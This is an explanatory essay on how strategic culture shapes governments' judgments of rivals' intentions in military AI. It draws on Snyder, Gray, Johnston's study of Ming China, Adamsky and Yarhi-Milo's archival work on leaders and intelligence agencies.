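# How strategic culture shapes judgments of rivals' intentions in military AI

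## What does it mean to judge a rival's intentions from its strategic culture?

Strategic culture is the set of beliefs, assumptions and habits about the use of force that a state's decision-makers share and pass on. Scholars have used the term since 1977, when an American researcher applied it to Soviet nuclear planning. Governments and analysts consider strategic culture, whether or not they call it that, when they ask what another country intends to do with a new weapon, and many now ask this about artificial intelligence. They infer the purpose of programmes they mostly cannot inspect from how the country has fought, what its officers write and teach, and what its leaders seem to fear.

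Suppose two states, A and B, buy the same AI targeting system from the same supplier. The software takes in drone video and radar signals, picks out vehicles and missile launchers, ranks them, and sends coordinates to the artillery. A third state borders both and can afford to guard only one border properly. State A has not sent troops abroad for fifty years, and its staff college teaches the defence of mountain passes. State B seized a province from a neighbour twelve years ago, and its officers write admiringly about surprise. Most people would guard the border with B. Since the equipment is identical, they must be relying on their beliefs about the two states.

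A state's capabilities are what its forces and resources would let it do, and its intentions are what it plans to do with them. Capabilities are usually easier to observe, because satellites can photograph missile bases but not plans. But capabilities are rarely enough to show how much danger a state poses. In a well-known example from the political scientist Alexander Wendt, retold by the security policy website New Paradigms Forum, a large number of British nuclear weapons threatens the United States far less than even a handful of North Korean ones.

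Even perfect knowledge of a rival's present intentions would leave a government uneasy. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that leaders who sincerely want to keep things as they are cannot bind their successors, and may change their own minds when new dangers or opportunities arise. Forecasters therefore want a basis for prediction that will outlast the current leaders. Culture seems like a good candidate because most scholars think it changes slowly.

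Military AI means any AI that armed forces use. Logistics staff use it to predict which engines will fail, and intelligence analysts use it to sort satellite images and intercepted messages. Some software proposes targets for a person to approve, while autonomous weapons, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Commanders can also use AI to compare possible courses of action. These uses can't be ranked by how hostile an intent they show, because software that halves the time an army needs to move a division to the frontier could be worth more to an invader than a more capable drone.

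### Snyder's question about the Soviet Union

Analysts first used the concept of strategic culture to understand a rival. American strategists of the 1970s had worked out doctrines of limited nuclear war, in which each side would fire a few weapons at chosen targets and hold the rest in reserve as a threat, so that some deterrence would continue during the war. This works only if both sides follow it. American analysts had generally assumed that Soviet leaders understood nuclear deterrence, the prevention of attack by the threat of retaliation, much as they did themselves. Lambeth (1978), in *How to Think About Soviet Military Doctrine*, complained that the American defence community had for years paid little attention to Soviet military thought and planned by Western strategic logic, which it treated as objective principle. He added that this approach carried little risk while the United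 States had a commanding lead in weapons.

Jack Snyder wrote *The Soviet Strategic Culture* (1977) for RAND, a research institute that advised the American military. The report challenged the assumption that Soviet leaders would observe the mutual restraint in targets and weapons on which American doctrines of limited nuclear war depended. Snyder traced a distinctively Soviet approach to strategy to historical, institutional and political causes, and argued that the American ideas conflicted with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs. Another survey of the evidence, *Soviet concepts and capabilities for limited nuclear war*, partly supports his argument. It found that Soviet writers showed some interest in limiting nuclear use but rejected the idea that anyone could fight a nuclear war in a highly limited way.

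Snyder defined strategic culture as the ideas, ingrained emotional reactions and habits of behaviour about nuclear strategy that a country's strategists share, having learned them through teaching or by copying one another. Kuznar, Heath and Popp (2023) compare this definition with later ones in *Strategic Culture*, a study for the staff of the American Joint Chiefs. They reviewed 22 published definitions and found broad agreement that strategic culture consists of beliefs, experiences, assumptions, attitudes and patterned behaviour that shape how an actor sees its security interests. Explaining a state's actions by its culture would be circular if that culture included everything the state does, so they counted only repeated, traditional behaviour, such as a habit of fighting in mass formations that military academies teach to each new class.

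The study of strategic culture kept its practical purpose. Colin Gray, a strategist who took up the idea soon after Snyder, recalled in *Strategic culture as context* (1999) that he and his colleagues had mostly wanted to remind their official clients that the Cold War opponent was specifically Soviet and Russian, not an interchangeable superpower "A" or "B". The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that deals with weapons of mass destruction, later had a report of more than 450 pages on the subject, *Comparative Strategic Cultures Curriculum* (2006), which Larsen edited. Scholars continued to dispute whether strategic culture explains behaviour at all, and Kuznar and his co-authors still call the question open.

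In his report, Snyder asked how Soviet leaders would conduct a nuclear war, not whether they wanted one. An officer corps may believe in striking early and hard because it wants conquest, or because it remembers the last invasion and expects another. The third state in the example above needs to know which of these is true of B, and it cannot learn that from a description of how B fights.

### Why fear and ambition look alike

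This difficulty is called the security dilemma. Steps that one state takes to defend itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind. No world government protects states from each other, so each has to protect itself. State A, worried about its mountain passes, buys the targeting system. The system could also help A's artillery cover an advance, and B's leaders cannot observe A's deliberations or know who will govern A in ten years, so they buy one too. A's leaders know they meant no harm, so they see no innocent reason for B to arm and conclude that B has hostile intentions. Both states have spent money and are now less safe, although neither wanted anything that belonged to the other.

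Jervis found an example of this thinking in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum said that Britain would gain a "considerable defensive advantage" if only Britain built a line, but that Russia would gain a "considerable offensive advantage" if only Russia built one, even though both lines would run to the same place. It never considered the possibility that neither country would build.

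Governments often fail to see that a rival may object to their actions out of fear. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally suggested to Dean Acheson, the American Secretary of State, that no nation had cause to fear the North Atlantic Treaty unless it was contemplating aggression. Acheson agreed, and said that any nation which claimed otherwise should remember the Biblical saying that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence of guilt rather than fear.

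Some governments really are planning to attack. A security-seeking state arms to protect what it has, while an expansionist state arms to change the existing order or take what others hold. A policy that suits one can be disastrous with the other. Restraint may calm a security-seeking state, but an expansionist one will take it as permission. In Jervis's account, British leaders' view of how the First World War began predisposed them in the 1930s to believe that Hitler wanted only to correct limited grievances. They pursued a policy that would have suited a Germany with such limited aims, and it helped bring about the war that devastated Europe.

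Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, doubted that behaviour alone is often enough to show whether a state is acting from hope of gain or fear of loss, since both can produce the same hostile act. If it were enough, he reasoned, states would notice when they were in a security dilemma and try to get out of it. Historians can consult the archives afterwards, but these do not always settle the question, because the answer can depend on how far they trace the motives behind a decision. Jervis's example is Nikita Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba in 1962. At first sight, Khrushchev was protecting Cuba and the Soviet Union, which is a defensive motive. Later research indicated that he also wanted to put pressure on the American position in West Berlin, which makes the motive offensive. But he cared about Berlin largely because he wanted to keep West Germany without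 nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which makes the motive defensive again.

Some states expand in order to feel safe. Jervis quotes a minister of Catherine the Great who held that whatever stops growing begins to rot. A government that believes this will frighten its neighbours whatever its deeper motive, and they will not be able to reassure it. The distinction between security-seeking and expansionist states is useful but rough, and a claim that a rival is "really" one or the other is usually incomplete.

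### The chain from a record to a policy

When B's current actions fit both fear and ambition, analysts turn to its strategic culture, hoping that its longer record will show which motive is more likely. This reasoning has five steps, and each can fail.

1. The analyst starts from a record of history and doctrine, which here means B's wars, its official teaching on how its forces should fight, and its officers' writings. The weak point is selection, because a long history usually contains enough wars and enough treaties to support more than one story.
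2. From the record the analyst draws a claim about culture, for instance that B's leaders regard force as a normal tool and prize surprise. The people who decide may not share the beliefs of the people who wrote the manuals, or may have abandoned them since.
3. The claim about culture gives rise to an expectation about aims: B will try to take more territory. A style of fighting is compatible with several aims, including defence against an invasion that B's leaders expect.
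4. The expectation guides the interpretation of a particular AI programme, so that the targeting system becomes a preparation for the next seizure. B may have bought it for duller reasons, such as a shortage of trained gunners or a ministry's wish to spend its budget.
5. The interpretation leads to a policy response, and the third state moves its own artillery to B's border. If the reading was wrong, this gives B a reason for the hostility that the analyst predicted.

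Snyder acknowledged several of these weaknesses in 1977. He stressed that the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, and that even deeply rooted beliefs could change, though slowly, when technology or other circumstances changed. He also stressed that the temptations and constraints of a crisis might influence Soviet leaders regardless of their doctrine. His point about technology applies directly to AI, because most of the wars in any state's record took place without it.

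Inferring aims from doctrine was particularly difficult in the Soviet case. Lambeth described two camps in the American debate. One took Soviet military writers at their word when they discussed fighting and winning a nuclear war, and connected those writings with the growth of the Soviet missile force. The other replied that professional officers wrote such things for their own purposes, including budget fights, and that the civilians in the Politburo who made the decisions did not necessarily agree. Lambeth thought both camps were partly right. He wrote that an outsider could learn a good deal about the leadership's general outlook from Soviet doctrine, but that the doctrine became dangerously misleading if read out of context as a "master plan" of Soviet goals.

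Even if every sentence in a briefing sounds fairly safe, the argument as a whole may be more likely than not to contain a faulty link. Suppose an analyst is 80 percent confident in each of the five links, given that the earlier ones hold. The probability that all five hold is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. These figures are only an illustration, and a faulty chain can still lead to a true conclusion by luck.

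The third state must still decide which border to guard. Jeannie Johnson, who edited a 2022 issue of the Journal of Advanced Military Studies on strategic culture, argues that American defence institutions study foreign cultures in short bursts during counterinsurgency wars and then stop, so their plans for conflict with great powers miss courses of action that an adversary would find plausible. She believes that adversaries know this and intend to exploit it. An analyst who refuses to consider culture still has to assume something about how the rival thinks, and will probably assume that it thinks in familiar ways.

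### Mirror-imaging and cultural essentialism

Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival reasons as one would oneself. *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (The Strategy Bridge, 2022) gives a Cold War example. American planners, an ocean away from their enemies, agonized over a long-range Soviet threat. Soviet leaders at first concentrated on the lands close to their own borders. The German invasion of June 1941 had marked them deeply, and they feared a rearmed Germany with nuclear artillery. A planner in Washington who asked what he would build in Moscow's place would have missed this focus on nearby threats.

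Cultural essentialism, the opposite mistake, means treating a nation's culture as fixed and uniform and explaining its actions by that supposed character. Gray came close to it when he wrote that Germans "cannot help but behave except under the constraints of Germanic strategic culture". He also wrote that strategic culture changes over time and that one community may have several. But someone who relied only on the sentence about Germans and used the Germany of 1941 as the model would have badly misjudged the West German governments of the following decades, which were reluctant to send soldiers abroad.

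An analyst trying to avoid one of these errors can easily fall into the other. Someone trained to distrust mirror-imaging looks for differences and may soon use them to explain everything. In the example, a mirror-imaging analyst in the third state would assume that B bought its targeting system for the same reason the third state would have, perhaps to spare its soldiers' lives. An essentialist would say that B has always been a conqueror. If B then pulled its artillery back from the frontier, the essentialist could call the withdrawal a trick, and nothing B did would ever count against the theory.

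Johnson and Kuznar and colleagues recommend a more laborious approach: finding out whose culture is at issue. A state's armies, ministries, parties and intelligence services each have their own habits, and only some of them have a say in any given decision. The third state would therefore ask who in B wanted the targeting system, who will control it, and whether those people were involved in seizing the province twelve years ago.

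## Does strategic culture explain how states behave?

Knowing whose culture is at issue helps only if culture affects what those people do. Scholars have argued about whether it does since the 1990s, most sharply in an exchange between Colin Gray and Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist who studies China. Both thought that culture matters, but they disagreed about how broadly to define it, and therefore about whether anyone could show that it matters.

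### Gray and Johnston

Johnston thought that the first writers on strategic culture, Gray among them, had reasoned in a circle. If an analyst's only evidence that a state has an aggressive culture is that it seized its neighbour's province, the culture cannot explain the seizure. In a passage that Gray quotes, Johnston complained that these writers had included both thought and action in the concept, then added technology, geography, ideology and past behaviour. Geography might be a rival explanation of why a state fights as it does, but once it counts as part of culture, nobody can test the two explanations against each other.

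Johnston wanted a definition of strategic culture narrow enough to test, so he left out behaviour and included only ideas about force that people take for granted and that lead them to rank some strategies above others. In *Caveat Emptor*, a talk on the strengths and weaknesses of the concept, Johnston (2023) reduced these ideas to three questions: how frequent conflict is in human affairs, how far disputes are zero-sum (one side can gain only what the other loses), and how well violence works. Leaders who answer "high" to all three have what he calls a hyper-militarist culture, and leaders at the opposite extreme have a hyper-pacifist one. Because the definition leaves out behaviour, a researcher can look for the answers in speeches and manuals and then check separately whether they match what the state does.

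Gray answered that every strategist has a culture. The officers who choose between two plans grew up in a particular society, trained in a particular service and learned from particular wars, so researchers have no culture-free behaviour to compare with behaviour shaped by culture. He likened anyone who tries to separate culture from behaviour to a doctor who believes that patients' bodies and minds are entirely separate. Walton (2021) defends Gray in *Pathfinder*, adding that even a theorist who tried to imagine strategy without culture could not set aside what they already knew about history and society.

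Gray's best case is Britain in the First World War. The British preferred to fight at sea, yet from 1916 to 1918 they fought as a major land power on the Continent. If strategic culture were supposed to predict decisions, this would count heavily against it. Gray said that culture explains why the role felt so unnatural to the British, but not why they took it on. He thought the concept helps an observer interpret a rival's behaviour but is much less suited to predicting it, which is a weaker claim than his critics attributed to him.

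This saves the concept but makes it harder to test. If Britain's maritime culture survives both a naval war and a huge land war, neither can count as evidence against it. Gray admitted that his early work had at times looked "perilously tautological". Poore (2003), in *What is the context*, found another problem. Gray says that all strategic behaviour is cultural, but he also says that geography and other outside pressures can force a state to act against its culture, which seems to place those pressures outside culture. Poore would have Gray treat them as cultural too and accept the circularity. Poore also criticised Johnston, who had accused Gray of writing essentialist studies of national character. He pointed out that Johnston must himself define the essence of each of two Chinese cultures before he can test them against each other.

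Johnston and Gray disagreed less than their tone suggests. In *Strategic cultures revisited* (1999), Johnston wrote that they agreed on a great deal, including the claim that strategic cultures are more than a by-product of material power. In *Out of the Wilderness*, a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, Gray (2006) called including behaviour in the definition a burning issue for theory builders but otherwise of no great significance. However, the choice also matters to governments. A government can use Gray's broad notion of context to explain what a rival has already done, but to forecast what the rival will do, it needs a claim that could turn out to be false. Johnston's definition at least allows for one.

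### A test on Ming China

Johnston tested his approach in *Cultural Realism* (1995) by asking whether China had a consistent strategic culture and, if so, how far it had shaped Chinese security policy. China was a good case because many scholars believed that Confucian teaching had made it unusually peaceful. They held that Confucian officials valued civil over military virtues, condemned aggressive war, and built walls where other empires would have sent armies.

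He began with the Seven Military Classics, a set of ancient works that includes Sunzi's *Art of War*. The Song dynasty compiled the set in the eleventh century and based its military examinations on it. If strategic culture passes from one generation to the next, a compulsory textbook is a likely route.

Johnston looked in each text for a ranking of strategies. Sunzi gives an unusually plain one, as Stevens (2026) explains in *Sunzi, the Military Classics, and the Chinese way of war by punishment*. It is best to wreck the enemy's plans by outwitting him, then to break up his alliances, then to fight his army, and last to besiege his cities. Where a text gave no such list, Johnston used two techniques to extract the ranking from its argument. He used cognitive mapping to break the argument into claims about cause and effect, for instance that a sudden attack leaves an enemy unable to respond,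 and to trace which actions end in security for the state. He used symbolic analysis to study the stock language for adversaries and for legitimate action against them. He then compared the rankings across the seven texts. If they had disagreed, he would have had to conclude that the classics contained no single strategic culture.

The classics broadly agreed on which strategy to prefer. Johnston distinguished accommodation, through diplomacy, trade or gifts, from static defence and from attack. The classics' practical advice forms what he called the parabellum paradigm, after the Latin saying that whoever wants peace should prepare for war. It holds that conflict is constant, the enemy is a threat, and a state that is strong enough should strike first. The classics also contain Confucian passages in which a virtuous ruler has little need of war, but Johnston found that these passages generally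 have no causal connection with the security of the state.

Johnston next studied the Ming dynasty, which ruled from 1368 to 1644 and worried for much of that time about the Mongols to its north. Ming officials advised the emperor on the Mongols in written documents called memorials. Johnston analysed these much as he had analysed the classics, and then assessed how they affected what the dynasty did. His theory would have failed if officials had ignored the classics or emperors had ignored the officials' advice. He found enough agreement to conclude that the strategic culture existed and influenced behaviour. Although the Ming were famous for their walls, their decision-makers tended to favour coercion and attack, and Johnston interpreted their calls for restraint as a response to military weakness. Confucian language mostly served to make the policy look legitimate.

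The Ming record fits a plain theory of power about as well as it fits Johnston's theory, because a calculating ruler with no particular culture would also attack raiders when he was strong and buy them off when he was weak. Johnston argues that this kind of realism is itself a culture, and that many unrelated societies may share it. If he is right, strategic culture can affect behaviour, but an observer can learn little from it about what makes China different from other states.

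Johnston's sample and coding are also open to objection. Military handbooks are likely to contain advice about fighting, and he tested them on only one dynasty and one frontier. His category of offensive action includes attacks on Mongols who were already raiding inside Ming territory, which most people would call defence. He also treats restraint as a result of weakness, without considering that the court may have kept its army weak because it disliked military solutions. On one realist reading of the period, Confucian ideas were more than decoration, since they led a weak Ming court to attack the Mongols when the balance of power was unfavourable.

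### From the Ming to the People's Republic

Johnston extended his conclusion to Communist China, citing how often it had used force in foreign-policy crises. Three centuries, a Manchu dynasty and two revolutions separate the end of the Ming from the state Mao Zedong founded, so his claim of continuity needs more evidence than the frequency of force.

Stevens makes the same leap with more detailed cases. He interprets the classics as advising a state to strike first, by surprise and with overwhelming force, and to stop before the war drains it. He finds this pattern in three Chinese campaigns. In 1962 China attacked India on two fronts, declared a ceasefire after a month and withdrew to its earlier positions, but kept the Aksai Chin region. In 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet soldiers on a disputed island in the Ussuri River and then withdrew. In 1979 China invaded Vietnam to punish it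 for occupying Cambodia and for allying with Moscow. The fighting lasted two weeks and killed an estimated 20,000 Chinese, and Vietnam stayed in Cambodia.

The resemblance is striking, but it is weak evidence that strategic culture explains the behavior. A surprise attack and a quick exit suit any state that fears a long war, whatever its officers have read. Stevens also lists places that China took and kept, including part of the Paracel Islands in 1974, Johnson Reef in 1988 and Scarborough Shoal in 2012, and he has to explain these separately, as opportunism.

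Xi Jinping has displayed one of the classics on his bookshelf, and contributors to a leading Chinese military journal have shown renewed interest in them. But Stevens concedes that China's political system under Xi is too closed for anyone to establish that leaders draw on the texts when they make decisions. He also leaves Mao's revolutionary thought for later research, although it is a much more recent influence on the Chinese army than anything from the Song dynasty.

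Stevens describes China's strategic culture as tactically offensive but strategically defensive. Whether an attack counts as defensive depends on what territory Beijing considers its own. China claims Taiwan and most of the South China Sea, so it could attack in either place and call it defence. Even if Stevens is right about how China fights, a neighbour would still need to know where Beijing thinks its territory ends.

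### Three armed forces and one technology

Researchers have firmer evidence about how armed forces adopt new equipment. In the 1970s and 1980s, precision-guided weapons, better sensors and faster computers let armed forces find and destroy targets far behind the front. Analysts came to call this the Revolution in Military Affairs, and it is probably the closest precedent for military AI. Dima Adamsky's *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010) compares how the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel responded to it.

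Adamsky found that the American, Soviet and Israeli armed forces acquired new weapons and rethought war in three different orders, although they had access to similar technologies. The Americans developed the weapons for about a decade without rethinking how they would fight. Soviet theorists worked out a new theory of victory before their forces had procured the technology. Israel was the first to use the weapons in battle and the last to develop a theory of them. According to Crosbie's review of Adamsky's book, the Israelis had studied Soviet military journals and kept up with American technology, and they combined the two in Lebanon in 1982. The theory later spread through the Israeli forces in a fashionable jargon that few officers understood, with disastrous results.

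Crosbie (2010) places Adamsky's book in a tradition that treats culture, rather than rationality, as the pivotal influence on military development. Adamsky drew on cultural psychology to show how culture might have this influence. Gray had earlier borrowed a related idea from the anthropologist Edward Hall, describing Russians as inclined to see each event as part of a larger web and Americans as inclined to take problems one at a time. A general staff with the first habit might well write a theory of future war before the weapons exist, while a staff with the second might build excellent missiles first and work out the theory later.

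Factors other than culture could also explain how the three states behaved. Soviet industry lagged in electronics, so Soviet officers had good reason to write about weapons they could not yet buy. Israel used the weapons first partly because it was at war. Farley (2010), in *Sunday Book Review*, adds that the three cases are parts of one larger story rather than independent observations. With only three cases, and with Israelis reading Soviet journals, nobody can separate the effects of culture from those of industry, opportunity and imitation.

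The comparison is still useful in practice, because an American analyst who assumed that Soviet forces would follow the American order would have looked for new weapons and missed the new theory. But Adamsky's sequence doesn't reveal a state's aims. The Soviet Union had a theory early and never fought NATO with it. Israel entered Lebanon before it had a theory, but that order doesn't show whether its leaders acted out of fear or ambition.

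### Subcultures, change and convenient language

Every state contains more than one strategic culture. Johnston identifies at least three in China. One is hyper-militarist and draws on Maoist ideas of struggle, Leninist fears of ideological contamination and ethnic stereotypes. Another is an ordinary realism about national interests. A third is the belief that trade and international institutions can keep conflict under control. In *From the Editor*, the introduction to a 2022 journal issue on strategic culture, Johnson also describes competing narratives within Iran and Russia. Gray adds that a submariner, a naval aviator and a special forces soldier each have their own outlook. With so many strands, an analyst can always find one that fits what the state has just done.

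Defenders reply that one strand usually dominates, and that an observer can identify it by looking at who holds office and controls the budget. This is reasonable, but the forecast then depends on politics as much as on culture, and a change of leaders can overturn it. Johnston suggests that analysts avoid national labels altogether and say that Chinese decision-makers currently have a certain type of strategic culture, rather than that Chinese strategic culture is of that type. He also warns of "maximum difference imaging", the tendency to exaggerate how much a rival differs from oneself, and thinks Americans and Chinese may be especially prone to it.

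Strategic cultures also change. Japan, like West Germany, reversed course. In 1940 it was conquering its neighbours, but by the late 1950s its constitution renounced war and its voters and politicians were wary of military force. The standard reply is that strategic cultures change slowly except after a great shock, and that total defeat and foreign occupation were clearly such a shock. Later events give this reply some support. After the Cold War, some realist scholars expected a united Germany and a rich Japan to seek nuclear weapons, as great powers had done before, but neither built them. However, American protection would also explain much of this restraint.

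Strategic culture sometimes changes without a national catastrophe. In Finland, support for joining NATO rose from about a quarter of the public to more than three quarters within months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Stevens describes how China revised its doctrine after watching other countries' wars. The Arab-Israeli war of 1973 suggested that Mao's lightly armed infantry would stand little chance against Soviet armour, and the Gulf War of 1991 prompted another revision two years later. Gray held that anything people can reshape from one decade to the next hardly counts as culture, but this makes it true by definition that culture changes slowly. In 1999 he also wrote that the United States was, for cultural reasons, relatively poor at special operations, though he noted that attitudes seemed to be shifting. That judgement is now out of date, as the United States relied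 heavily on special forces after 2001.

A more cynical objection is that leaders use culture to justify decisions they made for other reasons. Bradley Klein developed this idea in the 1980s, and Lock has since revived his approach in *Refining strategic culture*. The Ming officials Johnston studied used Confucius in this way. Stevens sees the same thing in China's account of the Korean War as a campaign to resist the United States and aid Korea, which omits that North Korea started the war by invading the South.

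A justification works best on people who already half believe it. Gray recounts that from 1942 to 1945 Hitler tried to draw strength from a common German belief that Germany had a historic duty to protect Europe from barbarians to the east. Leaders can share such beliefs, and Stevens allows that Chinese leaders may sincerely think of their wars as defensive. So official rhetoric is fairly good evidence of what a public will accept, but much weaker evidence of what the leaders want, because sincere and cynical leaders would give the same speech.

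### Predicting how a state will fight

*Lacunae in the Study of Culture in International Security* surveys research that uses culture to explain everything from the tactical habits of a single service to a nation's broadest interests. The case for cultural explanations is stronger for tactical habits. Armed forces train, buy equipment and revise their manuals every year, and they teach newcomers the established way of doing things. Observers therefore have many chances to see these habits and to find out when they have misjudged them. Decisions to start a war are rare, and a few people make them, often in response to something that culture does not settle, such as an opponent's sudden weakness or a threat to their own hold on power.

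Aims can also change while habits of fighting stay much the same. Gray points out that Soviet foreign policy changed radically in the second half of the 1980s, after a change in ideology and without any comparable change in American military strength. Most Soviet officers had trained well before then, and an analyst who knew how they expected to fight would have had little warning that their government was about to seek an end to the Cold War.

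Johnston's version of strategic culture comes closest to predicting an attack, because beliefs about whether violence works directly affect the willingness to use it. But the Ming officials he studied favoured attack only when the dynasty was strong enough. An analyst who applied his parabellum paradigm to a modern rival would therefore need to know how that rival's leaders judged the military balance, and an analyst using a theory based on power alone would need the same information.

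With military AI, this kind of evidence might support a guess about whether a rival will write its doctrine before or after it has working software. Because B's officers admire surprise, the state that borders both A and B has good reason to disperse its guns and keep the crews close to them, but that admiration is weak evidence that an attack will come this year.

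## How do governments and analysts infer intentions?

The state that borders A and B can judge B's intentions by more than what B's officers admire. It can count B's guns and estimate how many B will have in five years. It can watch whether B signs treaties, sends troops abroad or brings them home, and its president can meet B's president and form an impression of him. "In the Eye of the Beholder" (2013), an article that the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo expanded into the book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), examines which of these kinds of evidence governments use. She found that leaders and intelligence agencies relied on different kinds, and that leaders in particular did not behave quite as theorists of international relations had expected.

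### Costly signals

B's foreign minister may say that the targeting system is purely defensive. Since he would say this whether or not B planned to attack, theorists call the statement cheap talk and advise observers to ignore it. They recommend looking for costly signals, which are acts that a state with hostile aims would find too expensive or risky to fake. A state can send one by spending resources it cannot get back. It can also tie its own hands, for instance by joining an international organisation that can punish it for breaking the rules.

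Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), and Charles Glaser, in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), applied this logic to states that fear each other. In Glaser's account, a military build-up can convince a rival that the state wants to expand for reasons other than its own security. A freeze or a cut can reassure the rival, and so can a treaty, especially one that limits offensive weapons if inspectors can tell them from defensive ones. Suppose B scrapped the mobile bridges that its army would need to cross the river into its neighbour. B would lose little by this if it feared an invasion, but it would have to delay any invasion it was planning itself.

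An expensive act helps an observer infer a state's intentions only if the expense is harder for one kind of state to bear than for another, and the observer notices this. Military AI might take a tenth of a rival's defence budget, but a frightened government would spend that as readily as an ambitious one, so the expense alone would not show which kind the rival is.

### What leaders and agencies notice

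Yarhi-Milo studied American judgments of the Soviet Union under President Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term, and British judgments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. She sorted the judgments by whether observers saw the adversary as expansionist, content with its position, or opportunistic, meaning that it would welcome gains but not make large sacrifices for them. She then checked whether these judgments changed when the adversary's arsenal or behaviour changed, and what reasons observers gave for them.

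The Soviet arsenal grew throughout Carter's presidency, and by 1980 or 1981 it would have been able to destroy about four-fifths of America's Minuteman missile silos. Yet Carter, his national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski and his secretary of state Cyrus Vance hardly mentioned the build-up when they explained what they thought Soviet leaders wanted, and argued instead about Soviet actions abroad. When Soviet and Cuban forces backed Ethiopia against Somalia in 1978, Brzezinski saw it as part of a larger Soviet plan, while Vance thought Soviet leaders were exploiting an opportunity.

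The invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 persuaded Carter that the Soviet Union was expansionist, but Vance thought the Soviet motive was mainly defensive. Carter's reaction was partly personal. He believed he and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had reached an understanding at their Vienna summit six months earlier, and he took Brezhnev's explanation of the invasion as an insult to his intelligence.

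In 1987 and 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev made about as great a sacrifice as a government can make to signal its intentions. He accepted a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that required larger cuts from the Soviet Union than from the United States, began to withdraw from Afghanistan, and proposed competitive elections at home. Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, changed their minds about Soviet aims. But Reagan also cited his four summits with Gorbachev and his growing trust in him. Smaller gestures impressed Reagan too, such as exit permits for people whose names he had privately given to Gorbachev. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's former secretary of defence, still wrote in 1990 that neither the treaty nor the withdrawal meant that the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive designs.

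Personal impressions misled Neville Chamberlain. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon", and he believed this until Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had correctly concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler was determined to change the order in Eastern Europe, and soon. He reached this judgment through something close to a cultural reading of Germany, based on its past actions, Hitler's writings, German broadcasts and teaching, and the militarization of German society. Vansittart once said that he knew the Germans better than the armed services did. But Nevile Henderson, the ambassador in Berlin, had German friends and daily contact with the regime, and he was still prepared to trust Hitler's word six days before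 the invasion.

Intelligence agencies judged intentions by the military forces they could count. In the late 1970s, the American agencies disagreed about whether the Soviet Union was expansionist or merely opportunistic, but they all argued from its military strength, and those that rated Soviet forces more highly expected a more aggressive policy. In April 1938, the British Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. American analysts did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan had. Yarhi-Milo's explanation is that agencies are good at counting forces and devote most of their effort to it, then use the same figures to answer questions about plans.

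Leaders paid limited attention to these estimates. In an interview with Debenedetti (2016) in *Q&A*, Yarhi-Milo said that a leader's intuition sometimes has more effect than intelligence reports. Even intelligence chiefs could defer to that intuition. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under Carter, recalled that when he briefed the president, he had to remember that Carter had met Brezhnev and he himself had not.

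Yarhi-Milo did not ask which observers were right. Her three cases all involve Western democracies watching dictatorships, so they cannot show how Chinese or Russian leaders judge American intentions. Her evidence is also weaker on the British agencies than on the American ones, because the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence and the Chiefs of Staff had less reason to discuss it. She also runs some risk of calling information "vivid" only after it has changed somebody's mind. She concedes that her theory cannot predict when an observer will reconsider.

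Leaders and intelligence agencies infer intentions differently, as is well documented, and this affects how strategic culture shapes their judgments. Yarhi-Milo expects leaders to neglect doctrinal manuals as too abstract and colourless. If she is right, culture probably influences leaders mostly through expectations they already hold. In 1978, for example, Brzezinski summarised the hawkish view in Washington, which was largely his own, as a belief that the Soviet regime's "natural, historical, dominating impulse" was asserting itself with less restraint.

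### Seeing what one expects

Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) is the classic study of this problem. People try to keep their beliefs consistent, so they tend to fit new information into what they already think. Jervis later pointed out that observers can interpret even an act that involves sacrifice or risk differently, because they have different theories about what usually accompanies such acts. For example, an analyst who believes that governments start wars to distract their citizens will treat riots in a rival's capital as a warning of attack, while an analyst who doesn't believe this will not.

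Expectations can also lead officials to mistake a long-standing fact for a new threat. In 1979, reports of a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba caused near-panic in Washington, and Brzezinski took them as further evidence of Soviet expansionism. The panic subsided when officials realised that the brigade had been there since 1962.

Psychologists have described another habit that is especially damaging between rivals, which is that people tend to explain a rival's acts by its character and their own by circumstance. The third state believes that it buys drones because B has them, but that B buys them because of the sort of country B is. A suspicious observer may also explain a rival's hostile acts by character and its friendly ones by circumstance. American analysts in the mid-1980s attributed Gorbachev's conciliatory proposals to economic trouble and fear of Reagan's missile defence programme,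 and continued to assume that Soviet objectives had not changed. The economic trouble was real, but it did not rule out a change in Soviet objectives.

Jervis also argued that people see others as more calculating and centralised than they are, which the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki study notes list among the common misperceptions he identified. A country's military AI might consist of one general's pet project, a subsidy to a factory in a minister's home town, and some software bundled with a radar. A rival could easily see these as parts of a single plan.

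Around the time Snyder was warning about Soviet nuclear doctrine, the British scholar Ken Booth took up the general problem of cultural bias in strategy. His *Strategy and Ethnocentrism* (1979) examined how cultural distortions had affected the theory and execution of strategy, including threat assessment. Ethnocentrism is the habit of judging other groups by the standards of one's own, and one result is mirror-imaging. American analysts, for instance, treated the Soviet navy as a counterpart of their own, although *The Strategy Bridge* describes the Soviet force as defensive in orientation.

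Ethnocentrism can also take the form of contempt. According to *Racism, Stereotypes, and War*, an article in *International Security*, racism systematically distorts policymakers' judgments of the capabilities, intentions and resolve of allies and adversaries. An observer who thinks a rival is too backward to use AI well may underestimate its abilities and then, when its software works, suspect that it had been planning something all along.

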